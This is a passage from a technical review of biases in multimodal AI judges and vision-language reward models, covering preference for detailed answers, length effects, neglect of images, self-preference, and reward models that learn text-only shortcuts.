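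Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which builds the reference from the candidate answers themselves. The judge model first revises each answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image can't support, notes what it removed and why, and leaves the rest unchanged. In their example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact aircraft model can't be confirmed. It then merges the two revised answers into one text, called the anchor, and cuts the repetition. Finally, it compares the original answers with the anchor and the image and picks the better one. The anchor should confirm or correct every detail in either answer.

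The results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge are below. The last two columns apply the formulas for discrimination and lean to the published accuracies.

| Method | Overall accuracy | More informative answer better | More informative answer worse | Informativeness bias | Discrimination | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
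| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 1.17 | 0.70 |

When GPT-4o was given its own answer as a reference, it favoured detail less but was no better at telling when detail was wrong. Its informativeness bias fell by 10 points and its length bias fell from 32.9 to 16.9, but its overall accuracy also fell. BIRCH reduced the preference for detail by about as much and nearly tripled GPT-4o's ability to tell when detail was wrong, which accounts for the 9.3-point gain in accuracy. All three remedies need an extra call to the model, so extra computation alone can't explain why only BIRCH helped GPT-4o.

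BIRCH also improved the other seven judges on both benchmarks. The gains across all eight ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points, and models with better vision generally gained more. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 61.12% to 66.95%. However, BIRCH slows judging, increasing LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's time per pair from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

Much of the problem remains. GPT-4o's informativeness bias is still 44.8 points with BIRCH, and it scores 45.3% on misleading pairs, still below the 50% expected by chance. Zou and colleagues show two ways the method fails. In one pair, about an infographic, the correct figure was 5,200 million likes and the longer answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. In the other, the question was what a boy's balloon contained. GPT-4o correctly wrote in the anchor that it was gas, probably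 helium, but then preferred a detailed description of the balloon that never mentioned its contents.

A detailed reference may also put short answers at a disadvantage. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) gave judges reference answers to help them spot unsafe replies. GPT-4o caught more unsafe replies, but it also penalised safe replies as brief as a plain "no" because they differed from the more detailed references. A Gemini 3 judge did not penalise such replies. BIRCH's anchor contains the corrected details of both candidates, so a short correct answer will usually resemble it less than a long one does. This could partly explain why GPT-4o still gets most misleading pairs wrong.

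To show that the anchors are accurate, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score them for correctness. Anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38, against 3.10 and 3.21 for the original answers, and those by the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74. But judges are unreliable when a text is longer and more detailed, as the anchors are, so the improvement in agreement with people is better evidence of accuracy than GPT-5's scores.

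### Judges newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5

The newest commercial judges that Zou and colleagues tested are Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Studies of later models use other measures, so they can't show directly whether the 59-point gap has shrunk, but they suggest that the instructions matter and that judges now differ widely.

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) translated VL-RewardBench into 24 languages and also ran the English original. In English, GPT-5 agreed with people on 81.7% of the pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 78.6%, though Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 56.25% on this benchmark when Zou and colleagues used it as a plain judge. Laskar and colleagues' prompt puts correctness with respect to the image first, discourages unnecessary verbosity and tells the judge to avoid unsupported claims. The prompt that Zou and colleagues describe as common lists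 accuracy alongside several qualities that reward detail. Informativeness bias may therefore come partly from judges following instructions to reward depth and detail.

The two studies differ in more than their prompts. Laskar and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, and Zou and colleagues had corrected some of the labels. GPT-4o also doesn't show a similar gap, scoring 61.12% in Zou and colleagues' test and 65.8% in the results that *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists. An experiment that changed only the rubric would show how much of the bias comes from the instructions.

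In one of Laskar and colleagues' examples, which closely resembles the park bench, two answers describe a dog tied to a bench, and one adds an inscription that isn't there. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rejected the invented inscription in English, but when the same question and answers were in French, it preferred the answer with the inscription and described it as more detailed and precise. GPT-5 was far more consistent across languages, but it too was weaker on open-ended requests. It agreed with people on 83.6% of the pairs that test for hallucination and on only 60.9% of those with general instructions.

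Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested whether judges lower their scores when the image is missing. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, first with the proper image and then with a black one. The measure is the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop. A drop from 9 to 5, for example, is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.912, Claude Opus 4.5 0.680 and GPT-5.1 only 0.192. At that rate, an answer that GPT-5.1 scored at 9 with the proper image would still get about 7.5 with the black one.

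A judge might reasonably mistake a black image for a file error. Replacing the picture with an unrelated one is a fairer test, because the answer is then plainly false. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.96 on this test, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.296. Recent judges range from using the image almost fully to using it very little, and general ability doesn't predict where a model falls. Lee and colleagues also instructed judges to inspect the question, image and answer in turn, which helped a little. GPT-5 mini's average over all their tests rose from 0.612 to 0.645, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.660 to 0.726.

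The experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closest to testing informativeness itself. They kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only whether an explanation came with the answer. Fourteen judges had to accept or reject each answer in the main set, which has 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Adding a plain justification lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. In signal detection terms, the judges became more willing to accept an answer but no better or worse at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

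Explanations full of generic filler instead made judges slightly more likely to reject. Compared with the padded pairs, this is clearer evidence that specific content sways judges more than length does. The judges did use the image, since replacing it with a blank one lowered discrimination in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation that Cai and colleagues tried.

Results varied among the newer commercial judges. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of the wrong answers when they had no explanation and 27.1% when they had a plain one, and Gemini 3 Flash's rejection rate fell from 40.6% to 33.0%. Two other judges rejected more wrong answers when explanations were added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, a difference of six verdicts out of 96, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, however, explanations made GPT-5.6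 Luna more accepting.

Cai and colleagues also tested judges on 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came alone and 77% when they came with a persuasive explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet it still rejected 6.2 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they came with an explanation. So the failure in the park example persists in newer models, although on easy questions it affects a minority of verdicts.

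When persuasive explanations were present, judges rejected 13% more wrong answers if they first answered the question themselves, much like in the second remedy Zou and colleagues tried. They rejected 25% more if told to judge conservatively, but the effect of this instruction depended heavily on the model. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1.0 point.

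## Tests that disagree about how far judges favour length and style

To find out what influences a judge, Zou and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by which was more informative. Other researchers lengthened answers and scored them again, plotted scores against length, or compared a judge's ranking of models with people's. Their conclusions differ, sometimes about the same judge. In 2024, one group found that GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI, gave longer answers higher scores, and another found that it did not.

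### Making the same answer longer

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark that Zou and colleagues later reused. They collected about 17,000 answers from six models and had eleven judges score single answers from 1 to 5, pick the better of two, or rank several. Six of the researchers did the same tasks, with instructions to ignore length. Excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with them on 77.3% of pairs, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.490.

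GPT-4V and Google's Gemini both gave higher scores to longer answers. The longer answers might have been better, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without seeing the image or changing their original intent. The average score rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and by 0.75 with Gemini. These are large increases on a five-point scale, especially for Gemini, which gave most answers about 4 and seldom gave 1 or 2.

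The rewriting probably changed more than length, though. An answer can keep its intent and still gain details, and GPT-4 couldn't see the images, so it could only lengthen answers by repeating what they said, adding general knowledge or inventing details. It may also have written better prose than some of the models whose answers it rewrote. Also rewriting the answers at their original length would have shown how much of the rise came from polish.

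Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test as a side experiment to *MM-JudgeBias*. They lengthened 200 answers by hand, adding redundant or filler sentences that left the content unchanged. Five judges then compared each original with its padded version in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer could not explain the result. Padding swayed the judges more than changing the order did, and some strongly favoured the padded version.

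Lee and colleagues' result seems to contradict those of Lukassen and colleagues, whose text-only judges from 2026 gave padded answers lower scores, and Cai and colleagues, who found that filler made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues compared two versions with the same content, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. The same preference may hardly matter when one answer is plainly better. The tests also used different judges, which vary a great deal.

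*Judging the Judges* (2026), a text-only study, pads answers with filler in one test and cuts them short in another, so that the longer version is more complete only in the second test. A judge that cares only about length will choose the longer version in both tests, while one that recognises completeness will choose it only in the second. The Llama judge preferred padded answers (+0.44, where zero means no preference) and chose the complete answer over the shortened one 88% of the time. Claude leaned slightly against padding (−0.12) and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. A judge can therefore favour length for its own sake and still recognise a more complete answer.

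### What a flat plot of length against score can hide

*PROMETHEUS-VISION* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported no length bias. The researchers trained their judge, Prometheus-Vision, which has 13 billion parameters, on 150,000 answers that GPT-4V had each written to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. They took care that the higher-scoring answers were not longer. To check the judge, they drew a box plot of answer lengths at each score it gave. Neither Prometheus-Vision nor GPT-4V indiscriminately favoured longer answers. The researchers thought this was because both judges graded answers one at a time instead of comparing two.

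A box plot can't establish that. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of the answer plus a bonus for length. Then

slope of score against length = bonus per word + slope of quality against length.

If a judge adds 0.3 points per 100 words, but the model writes longer answers to harder questions and those answers are 0.3 points worse per 100 words, the plot is flat despite the bonus. This is quite possible here because all the answers in the plot came from GPT-4V, so the differences in length would come largely from the questions. Differences in quality can also produce an upward slope, so the one Chen and colleagues first saw needed an experiment to back it up.

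The explanation about single grading doesn't fit the other evidence either, because Chen and colleagues' judges, including GPT-4V, were also grading answers one at a time when the scores rose. The rubric is a likelier explanation. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave the judge a separate rubric for every question, along with a reference answer. Under one rubric, the judge checks whether the answer shows an understanding of a parody of the Mona Lisa and compares it suitably with the original. Such specific criteria leave the judge less room to reward general thoroughness than an instruction to consider depth and detail does.

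*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) offers some support from newer models. Under its rubrics, the correlation between caption length and score was −0.079 (not statistically significant) for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.172 for Kimi-K2.6, so length accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in scores. Each correlation is again within one model's captions, so the objection to the box plot applies here too. Padding the captions and scoring them again would be a direct test.

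### Agreement about captions and agreement about models

Judges look considerably better in *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025). Graduate students made 6,522 comparisons between detailed captions of everyday photographs, written by 14 models and by people, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison. Their guidelines were to penalise hallucinations strictly, ignore length and style, and prefer the shorter of two equally good captions if the longer was noticeably too long. In one pair, a model wrote that a kitten was standing on its hind legs to grab a stick from a dog's mouth, and a person wrote that it was leaping at the dog's face. The person's caption won because it described the kitten's posture more accurately.

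Cheng and colleagues then tried to reproduce these verdicts automatically. METEOR, an older measure, counts the words and synonyms a caption shares with a human-written one. CLIPScore uses a model that places images and text in a common space, and measures how close the caption is to the image. The simplest method was to pick the longer caption.

| Method | Agreement on single comparisons, ties included | Rank correlation with people's ranking of models |
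|---|---|---|
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a person's caption as reference | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | not applicable |

GPT-4o beat the length rule by only 4.3 percentage points on single comparisons but did far better at ranking models, because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of comparisons while a consistent preference for one model's captions does not. To measure such preferences, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under a method with its win rate among people. The average difference was 4.4% for GPT-4o and 8.2% for METEOR, and the length rule was particularly biased. A method can therefore agree with people about as often as METEOR does and still rank models wrongly.

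A judge can produce good rankings and still favour length in individual comparisons. GPT-4o agreed with people 62.8% of the time, and the length rule did so 58.5% of the time. If GPT-4o was right in every case where the length rule was right, it was right in only about 10% of the rest. It could also have been right in every case where the length rule failed and in 36% of the others. Reporting its accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the shorter caption would show where it falls between these extremes.

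There are also good reasons to expect less bias here than Zou and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt similar to the annotators' guidelines, which focuses on precision and penalising hallucination. Every caption also answers the same sort of request, so people had no short factual replies to compare with long ones. *CapArena* shows that a judge with careful instructions can rank captioning models well, but it doesn't show that the judge can be trusted on any one pair of captions.

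Judges did worse on charts. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Judging the Judges*, which predates the text-only study of the same title. The models judged chart captions and answers to questions about charts, all written by two commercial models. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict in 35.8% of cases for the most consistent judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, and in 79.2% for the least consistent. Length bias ranged from 21.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 76.4 for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specially for judging and was the most accurate judge in the study.

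That combination has two possible explanations. The reference verdicts came mainly from GPT-4o and from LLaVA-Critic-70B, a larger version of the same judge, so if these models also favoured longer answers, the judge's agreement with them would count as accuracy. One of the criteria was also informativeness, on which a longer answer often deserves to win. Two annotators checked 100 answers, and their ratings differed from the reference models' by less than one point on a five-point scale, but this doesn't show whether the reference models favoured length.

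The length figures are also hard to interpret. Laskar and colleagues define length bias by whether a judge's wrong choices are associated with length, and treat lower values as better. If 76.4 is the percentage of wrong choices in which the judge picked the longer answer, then the neutral value is near 50, 21.5 would indicate a preference for shorter answers, and zero would be as bad as 100. The study does show that small judges make very different mistakes, but its definition of length bias is too loose to make its ranking of them very reliable.

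### Changing the image or the question

*MM-JudgeBias* mostly keeps the answer fixed. Lee and colleagues took 1,804 test cases from 29 existing benchmarks, altered the question, the image or both in nine ways, and recorded how the score changed. Five of the changes should lower the score: removing the question, the image or both, and swapping in an unrelated question or image. The other four should not affect it, and include flipping or recolouring the image and adding a description of the image to the question.

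Write y for the original score, ŷ for the score after the change, and S for the top of the scale, which is 10. For the changes that should lower the score, the measure is bias-deviation, the same proportional drop as in the black-image test:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1).

A rise in the score counts as 0. For changes that should not matter, the measure is bias-conformity:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y).

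For example, if a score moves from 7 to 8 after someone flips the picture, BC is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Higher is better on both measures, but they have to be read together, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would have a perfect BC and a BD of zero.

The largest contrast is between swapping the question and swapping the image. With an unrelated question, the average BD was 0.976, so nearly all judges cut the score almost to the minimum. With an unrelated image, it was 0.516. Judges reliably notice when an answer doesn't fit the question, which they can tell from the text alone, but are much less reliable at noticing when it doesn't fit the image. With neither a question nor an image, the average was 0.547, so many judges still gave the answer substantial marks.

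Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with three judges that could decline to give a score, which partly addresses the earlier worry that a judge might mistake a black image for a file error. GPT-5 mini declined in 17.2% of all cases and in nearly half of the cases with missing parts. When it did give a score, it was no better than before. Its average BD on the cases with missing parts fell from 0.223 to 0.153, apparently because it had declined the easier ones.

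Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, usually helped:

| Judge | All nine tests, without reasoning | With | Black image, without reasoning | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.539 | 0.680 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.237 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.738 | 0.655 | 0.336 | 0.177 |

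Qwen3-VL-8B is the exception, and it lost most where it should have noticed that something was missing. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found the opposite of the general pattern. When they made GPT-4V go through three extra steps before judging, its agreement with people on pairs fell from 80.6% to 72.8%, and Gemini's fell from 72.3% to 37.7%. The extra steps reduced hallucinations in the judges' written analyses, but Chen and colleagues suggest that any remaining misreading of the picture in an early step could carry through to the verdict. Newer models read images better and are trained in long reasoning, which may be why adding steps before judging now tends to help.

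Specialised training gave mixed results. The two LLaVA-Critic models averaged 0.647 and 0.628, and the two Prometheus-Vision models 0.563 and 0.540, all below the overall average of 0.679. Lee and colleagues argue that these scores are still better than one would expect from the older models the judges were built on, but they did not test those models. The larger LLaVA-Critic was steadier than the smaller one on changes that shouldn't matter, but worse at noticing an unrelated image (0.250 against 0.452). Its scores also varied less from one answer to the next, so some of its steadiness may be insensitivity to differences of any kind. The evidence for training is better when judges compare pairs of answers. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 14.7%.

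### Judges that prefer their own captions

Models also differ in phrasing and in which details they mention, and a judge may favour captions that resemble its own. High scores for its own captions don't prove this, because those captions may be good. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, devised a method called Philautia-Eval to separate this bias from caption quality. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, and all twelve scored every caption, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

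The average scores form a table with a row for each model as a writer and a column for each model as a judge. Koyama and colleagues first rescale every column to the same mean and spread, which removes the difference between strict and generous judges. They then rescale every row in the same way, which removes the judges' shared opinion of each model's captions. Each entry now measures, in standard deviations, how far a judge departs from the others' view of the same captions. The entry for a model judging itself is its philautia score, from the Greek for self-love.

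All twelve philautia scores were above zero, with and without reference captions. Without them, GPT-4o scored 1.08, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.84 and InternVL2.5-8B 3.03. The largest possible score with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost alone in rating its captions so highly. The score doesn't show how many marks the preference was worth, because a small difference in marks produces a large score if the other eleven judges agree closely.

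Some judges also favoured related models. For example, LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high marks to two later LLaVA models whose developers had reused parts of its training. Koyama and colleagues reduced the problem by combining five judges in a weighted panel. The panel had a philautia score of 0.15 and agreed with human ratings of captions about as well as GPT-4o did.

One caption shows why such a preference is hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who is not in the picture. Most judges marked this caption below their average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks. It may have favoured its own phrasing, or it may have misread the wood both as writer and as judge. The rescaling can't separate these explanations, since both make a judge more generous to its own captions than others are. Every caption is one sentence, so length plays no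 part in the design, and the study shows that judges can have preferences that a correction for length would miss.

### Poor sight or a preference for detail

Li and colleagues found that judges erred on more than 67% of pairs that tested whether they could detect or identify an object, against 41.8% of pairs that required reasoning. They conclude that the main weakness of judges is perception rather than reasoning. If so, a judge that chooses a detailed false answer may simply have missed the error.

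Li and colleagues' benchmark is well suited to ruling out length as the cause. They discarded pairs in which both answers were right and only the style differed, and the differences in length between the better and worse answers centre on zero. But their comparison of perception with reasoning is unfair. They kept only the perception pairs that four small judges had all got wrong and didn't filter the reasoning pairs this way, which was bound to make the perception pairs look harder. Among the strongest judges, the gap was small or reversed. GPT-4o got 67.6% of the hallucination pairs and 70.5% of the reasoning pairs right, while Gemini-1.5-Pro got 72.5% and 64.2%.

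Misreading the images can't alone explain results below the 50% expected from guessing, either. Qwen2-VL-72B chose the right answer in only 32.8% of the hallucination pairs, so something about the false answers led it to favour them. This is again partly due to the filter, which selects pairs whose wrong answer is likely to mislead a judge, and one of the four small judges was a smaller version of the same model.

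One pair of answers responds to a question about how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The better answer gives three of each. The other gives two sinks and four mirrors, and mentions sensor taps and matching hand dryers. Three judges chose the wrong answer. Qwen2-VL-7B reported two sinks and four mirrors, which suggests it misread the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got the number wrong, but it praised the extra details too.

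A small model, again with invented numbers, shows how the two causes interact. Let s be the chance that a judge settles the disputed point correctly from the image. If it doesn't, let it choose the more detailed answer with probability d. Its accuracy is then

s + (1 − s)d when the true answer is the more detailed one, and

s + (1 − s)(1 − d) when the false answer is.

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.8, accuracy is 84% in the first case and 36% in the second. Without a preference (d = 0.5), it is 60% in both. So poor sight lowers accuracy in both cases, while a preference for detail moves errors from the first to the second. The gap between the two is (1 − s)(2d − 1). Raising s to 0.8 while leaving d unchanged shrinks it from 48 points to 12, so better sight can make a judge look less biased even if its preference for detail is the same.

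An experiment to test whether a judge miscounts or favours detail would keep the disputed fact fixed and change which answer contains the extra detail. In the restroom example, one version would mention the taps and hand dryers in the answer with three sinks, and the other would mention them in the answer with two. A judge that only miscounts would make the same mistakes in both versions, while one that favours detail would change its verdict. The extra details would have to be true to avoid introducing a second error.

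Asking the judge directly how many sinks there are would also show whether a low s in the formula means that it can't count them or that it can but doesn't. Park and colleagues' two judges had answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the cases where they chose wrongly, so poor sight explains some of their errors but not most of them.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) tried to hold style constant. The benchmark separates its 5,211 pairs of answers into those with one right and one wrong answer and those in which both are right or both wrong and people preferred one. For questions on specialist knowledge and mathematics, they sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a right one with a wrong one, so that neither came from a better writer. Experts then removed 40% of these pairs because the right answer relied on faulty reasoning.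 The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 72% of the whole benchmark, and most judges were weak on reasoning. Differences in style between models can't be the main cause of the judges' mistakes on the mathematics pairs.

### Confident and hedged answers

*Multimodal RewardBench* also comes closest among these benchmarks to testing confident wording. In 508 of its pairs, the image shows a person and the question is about something nobody can tell from appearance, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The better answer is "unclear" and the worse one is a guess. A judge that prefers confident answers should do badly on these pairs. But one that does well may only have learned to avoid stereotypes about people, and could still accept an invented park name.

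The two answers also make different claims. No pair in this set contains a confident and a hedged version of the same claim. Fein and colleagues compared such versions for text and found that reward models gave hedged ones lower scores. That may not hold for images, where a judge can check the claim against the picture.

For images, a controlled test would need four cases. "There is a man in a blue jacket" and "There may be a man in a blue jacket" would each appear with a photograph that shows the man and with one that doesn't. A good judge should prefer the confident sentence when he is clearly there and the hedged one when he is not. A judge that chose the same sentence both times would be rewarding confident or cautious wording regardless of its accuracy.

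## Reward models that learn the wording instead of the image

A reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any pattern in the wording that the chosen answers share, such as greater length. Such a pattern is a text-only shortcut because it predicts the chosen answer without using the image. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset won't reveal the shortcut, because the pattern is just as common there.

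In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one dataset at a time and tested each model on three. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers by a dozen models. In POVID, GPT-4V inserted errors into reference answers. *RLHF-V* (2023) pairs a model's answers with people's corrections of them.

Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues left the part that encodes images unchanged and trained the rest for one pass through the data. They kept test images out of the training sets.

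### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on all three test sets.

| Trained on | Training questions | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 16,336 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on familiar data and 68.1% on pairs from another source. Guessing would get 50%, so they lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. The POVID model made no mistakes on POVID data but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

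More training data hardly helped. When Li and colleagues cut the VLFeedback training set from 79,000 questions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

Part of the fall may come from differences in how the datasets judge answers, rather than from shortcuts. VLFeedback's labels average ratings for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, while the rejected answers in POVID are worse only because of their inserted errors. A reward model that learned one of these standards perfectly would still lose some accuracy on the other. Li and colleagues, however, assume that all three datasets share the same aim of faithful and helpful answers.

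### Training and testing without the images

To find out how much the models needed the images, Li and colleagues removed them during training, during testing, or both. These are the accuracies on familiar data:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
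| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A reward model that never saw an image was only 1.2 points worse on average than one that always did. Prompted judges also kept much of their accuracy without the image, but they hadn't been trained on the benchmark's own pairs. The reward model had thousands of examples from which to learn what a chosen answer sounds like.

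The last row suggests that the ordinary models did use the images a little. Removing the images at test time hurt their performance more than it hurt that of models trained without images, especially on VLFeedback. Some of that drop could also have occurred because the ordinary models weren't trained to score answers without an image.

On familiar data, though, these results can't show whether an ordinary reward model relies on the image or the wording. Both kinds of model will mostly reach the same verdict, so their accuracies will be close. Their verdicts will differ only on pairs where the wording points to the wrong answer.

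### Shortcut-failure degradation

Li and colleagues isolate such pairs with a second reward model. It starts from the same weights as the ordinary one and trains on the same pairs, but without the images. They then give it an unfamiliar test set. The pairs it gets right form one group and the pairs it gets wrong form another. The ordinary model, with images, judges both groups, and

shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

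A model that judged by the image alone should do about equally well on both groups if they are equally hard. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, the gap between the groups ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Suppose the text-only model is right on 60% of unfamiliar pairs, and the ordinary model has the average accuracy of 68.1% and the average gap of 39.5 points. The ordinary model would then be right on 83.9% of the pairs the text-only model gets right, but on only 44.4% of the pairs the text-only model gets wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

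The two groups are probably not equally hard. Both models start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, so they would share some mistakes even if neither used a shortcut. Wrong labels also widen the gap, as they do for informativeness bias. If 10% of a test set's labels are wrong at random and the text-only model picks the truly better answer 70% of the time, a perfect judge would have a shortcut-failure degradation of 16 points. That is more than the lowest value Li and colleagues found, but far less than their average. Splitting the pairs with a second model that had seen the images would show how large the gap is when shared mistakes have other causes.

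A text-only model can also be right for good reasons. If one answer ignores the question or contradicts itself, a reader can reject it without seeing the image. Even then, the measure counts agreement with the text-only model as reliance on a shortcut.

### Length is only one of the shortcuts

Length is the most obvious candidate for a shortcut, but the best rule using only length picks the longer answer in VLFeedback and RLHF-V and the shorter one in POVID. The third column below shows how well that rule does on each dataset.

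| Dataset | Chosen answer is longer | Best length rule | Text-only reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 31.5% | at most 68.5% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | 59.8% | 59.8% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | 67.8% | 67.8% | 85.5% |

A reward model trained on POVID can therefore learn to prefer short answers, and one trained on RLHF-V can learn to prefer long ones. This may be why the POVID model did so badly on RLHF-V, where preferring the shorter answer would usually be wrong.

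But the text-only models were 18 to 31 points more accurate than any length rule, so they were using something in the wording besides length. Li and colleagues confirmed this by discarding test pairs until the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the rejected answer was, so that a length rule would be right half the time. The text-only models' accuracy fell slightly but remained high.

The results on unfamiliar data also rule out length as the whole explanation. The model trained on VLFeedback, where the longer answer usually wins, still scored 89.5% on POVID, where the longer answer usually loses. Both datasets take questions from a collection called LLaVA-Instruct, which may have made the transfer easier.

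In *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the identity of the model that wrote an answer is a likely shortcut. At least four models answered each question, and GPT-4V rated the answers from 1 to 5. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70, those of LLaVA-1.5-7B 3.95 and those of the weakest model 2.35. A reward model that can recognise these models by their style can predict many of the labels. Its predictions will usually favour the better answer, because the stronger models do write better answers, but they will be wrong when a strong model makes a mistake about the image and a weak one doesn't.

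Human annotators agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of 200 pairs from this dataset, the same rate at which they agreed with one another. The text-only reward model agreed with GPT-4V on 85.4% of its test pairs. The samples differ, but a model trained on GPT-4V's verdicts seems to predict them from the wording alone better than people who can see the image. Li, Xie and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-4V may favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses".

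### Traces of the inserted errors in POVID

The way Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* helps explain the perfect score on it. They used 17,000 answers from LLaVA-Instruct as the chosen answers and asked GPT-4V to write a confusing wrong version of each with the same main meaning. Their prompt suggested three kinds of error: objects that often appear in such scenes but are not in the image, wrong numbers or relationships, and changed attributes such as colour.

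One image shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The original answer describes the men, the television and some boats in the background. GPT-4V's version adds that the men have fishing poles, that one of them is fishing, and that the poles add a unique touch to their day. A reader would find fishing poles on a boat plausible, if anything more so than the television.

A reward model can also learn to detect wrong answers in which no single claim is implausible. It is trained on thousands of pairs in which GPT-4V has worked a commonplace detail into a finished text, and it can learn what such insertions look like. Li and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the models associate bad answers with descriptive details the question didn't call for. When the researchers slightly reworded two answers in one such case, both the text-only model and the ordinary one scored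 the wrong answer higher. This is a single constructed example, but it is consistent with the collapse on other datasets.

A formula in Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, makes the general point. Let p(y) be the probability that the process behind the chosen answers produces answer y for a given image and question, and q(y) the same probability for the process behind the rejected ones. With unlimited data, no restriction on the scores, and chosen and rejected answers drawn independently, the loss is lowest when

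score of y = (1/β) × log [p(y) / q(y)] + a constant,

where β is a fixed scale. The score measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen pile than of the rejected one. Truth enters only as one of the differences between the piles, alongside author, length and style. If a commonplace extra detail is four times as likely in a rejected answer as in a chosen one, then with β = 1 and all else equal it costs an answer log 4, or about 1.4 points. A model that doesn't look at the image charges this penalty whether or not the detail is true.

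So a reward model trained on POVID may have the opposite fault to the judges that prefer detail. It would probably score "A brown dog on a beach, next to a red ball" above the description with the man in the blue jacket. That ranking is correct if the man isn't in the image, but the model might well give the same ranking if he is.

### Policies trained on the same data

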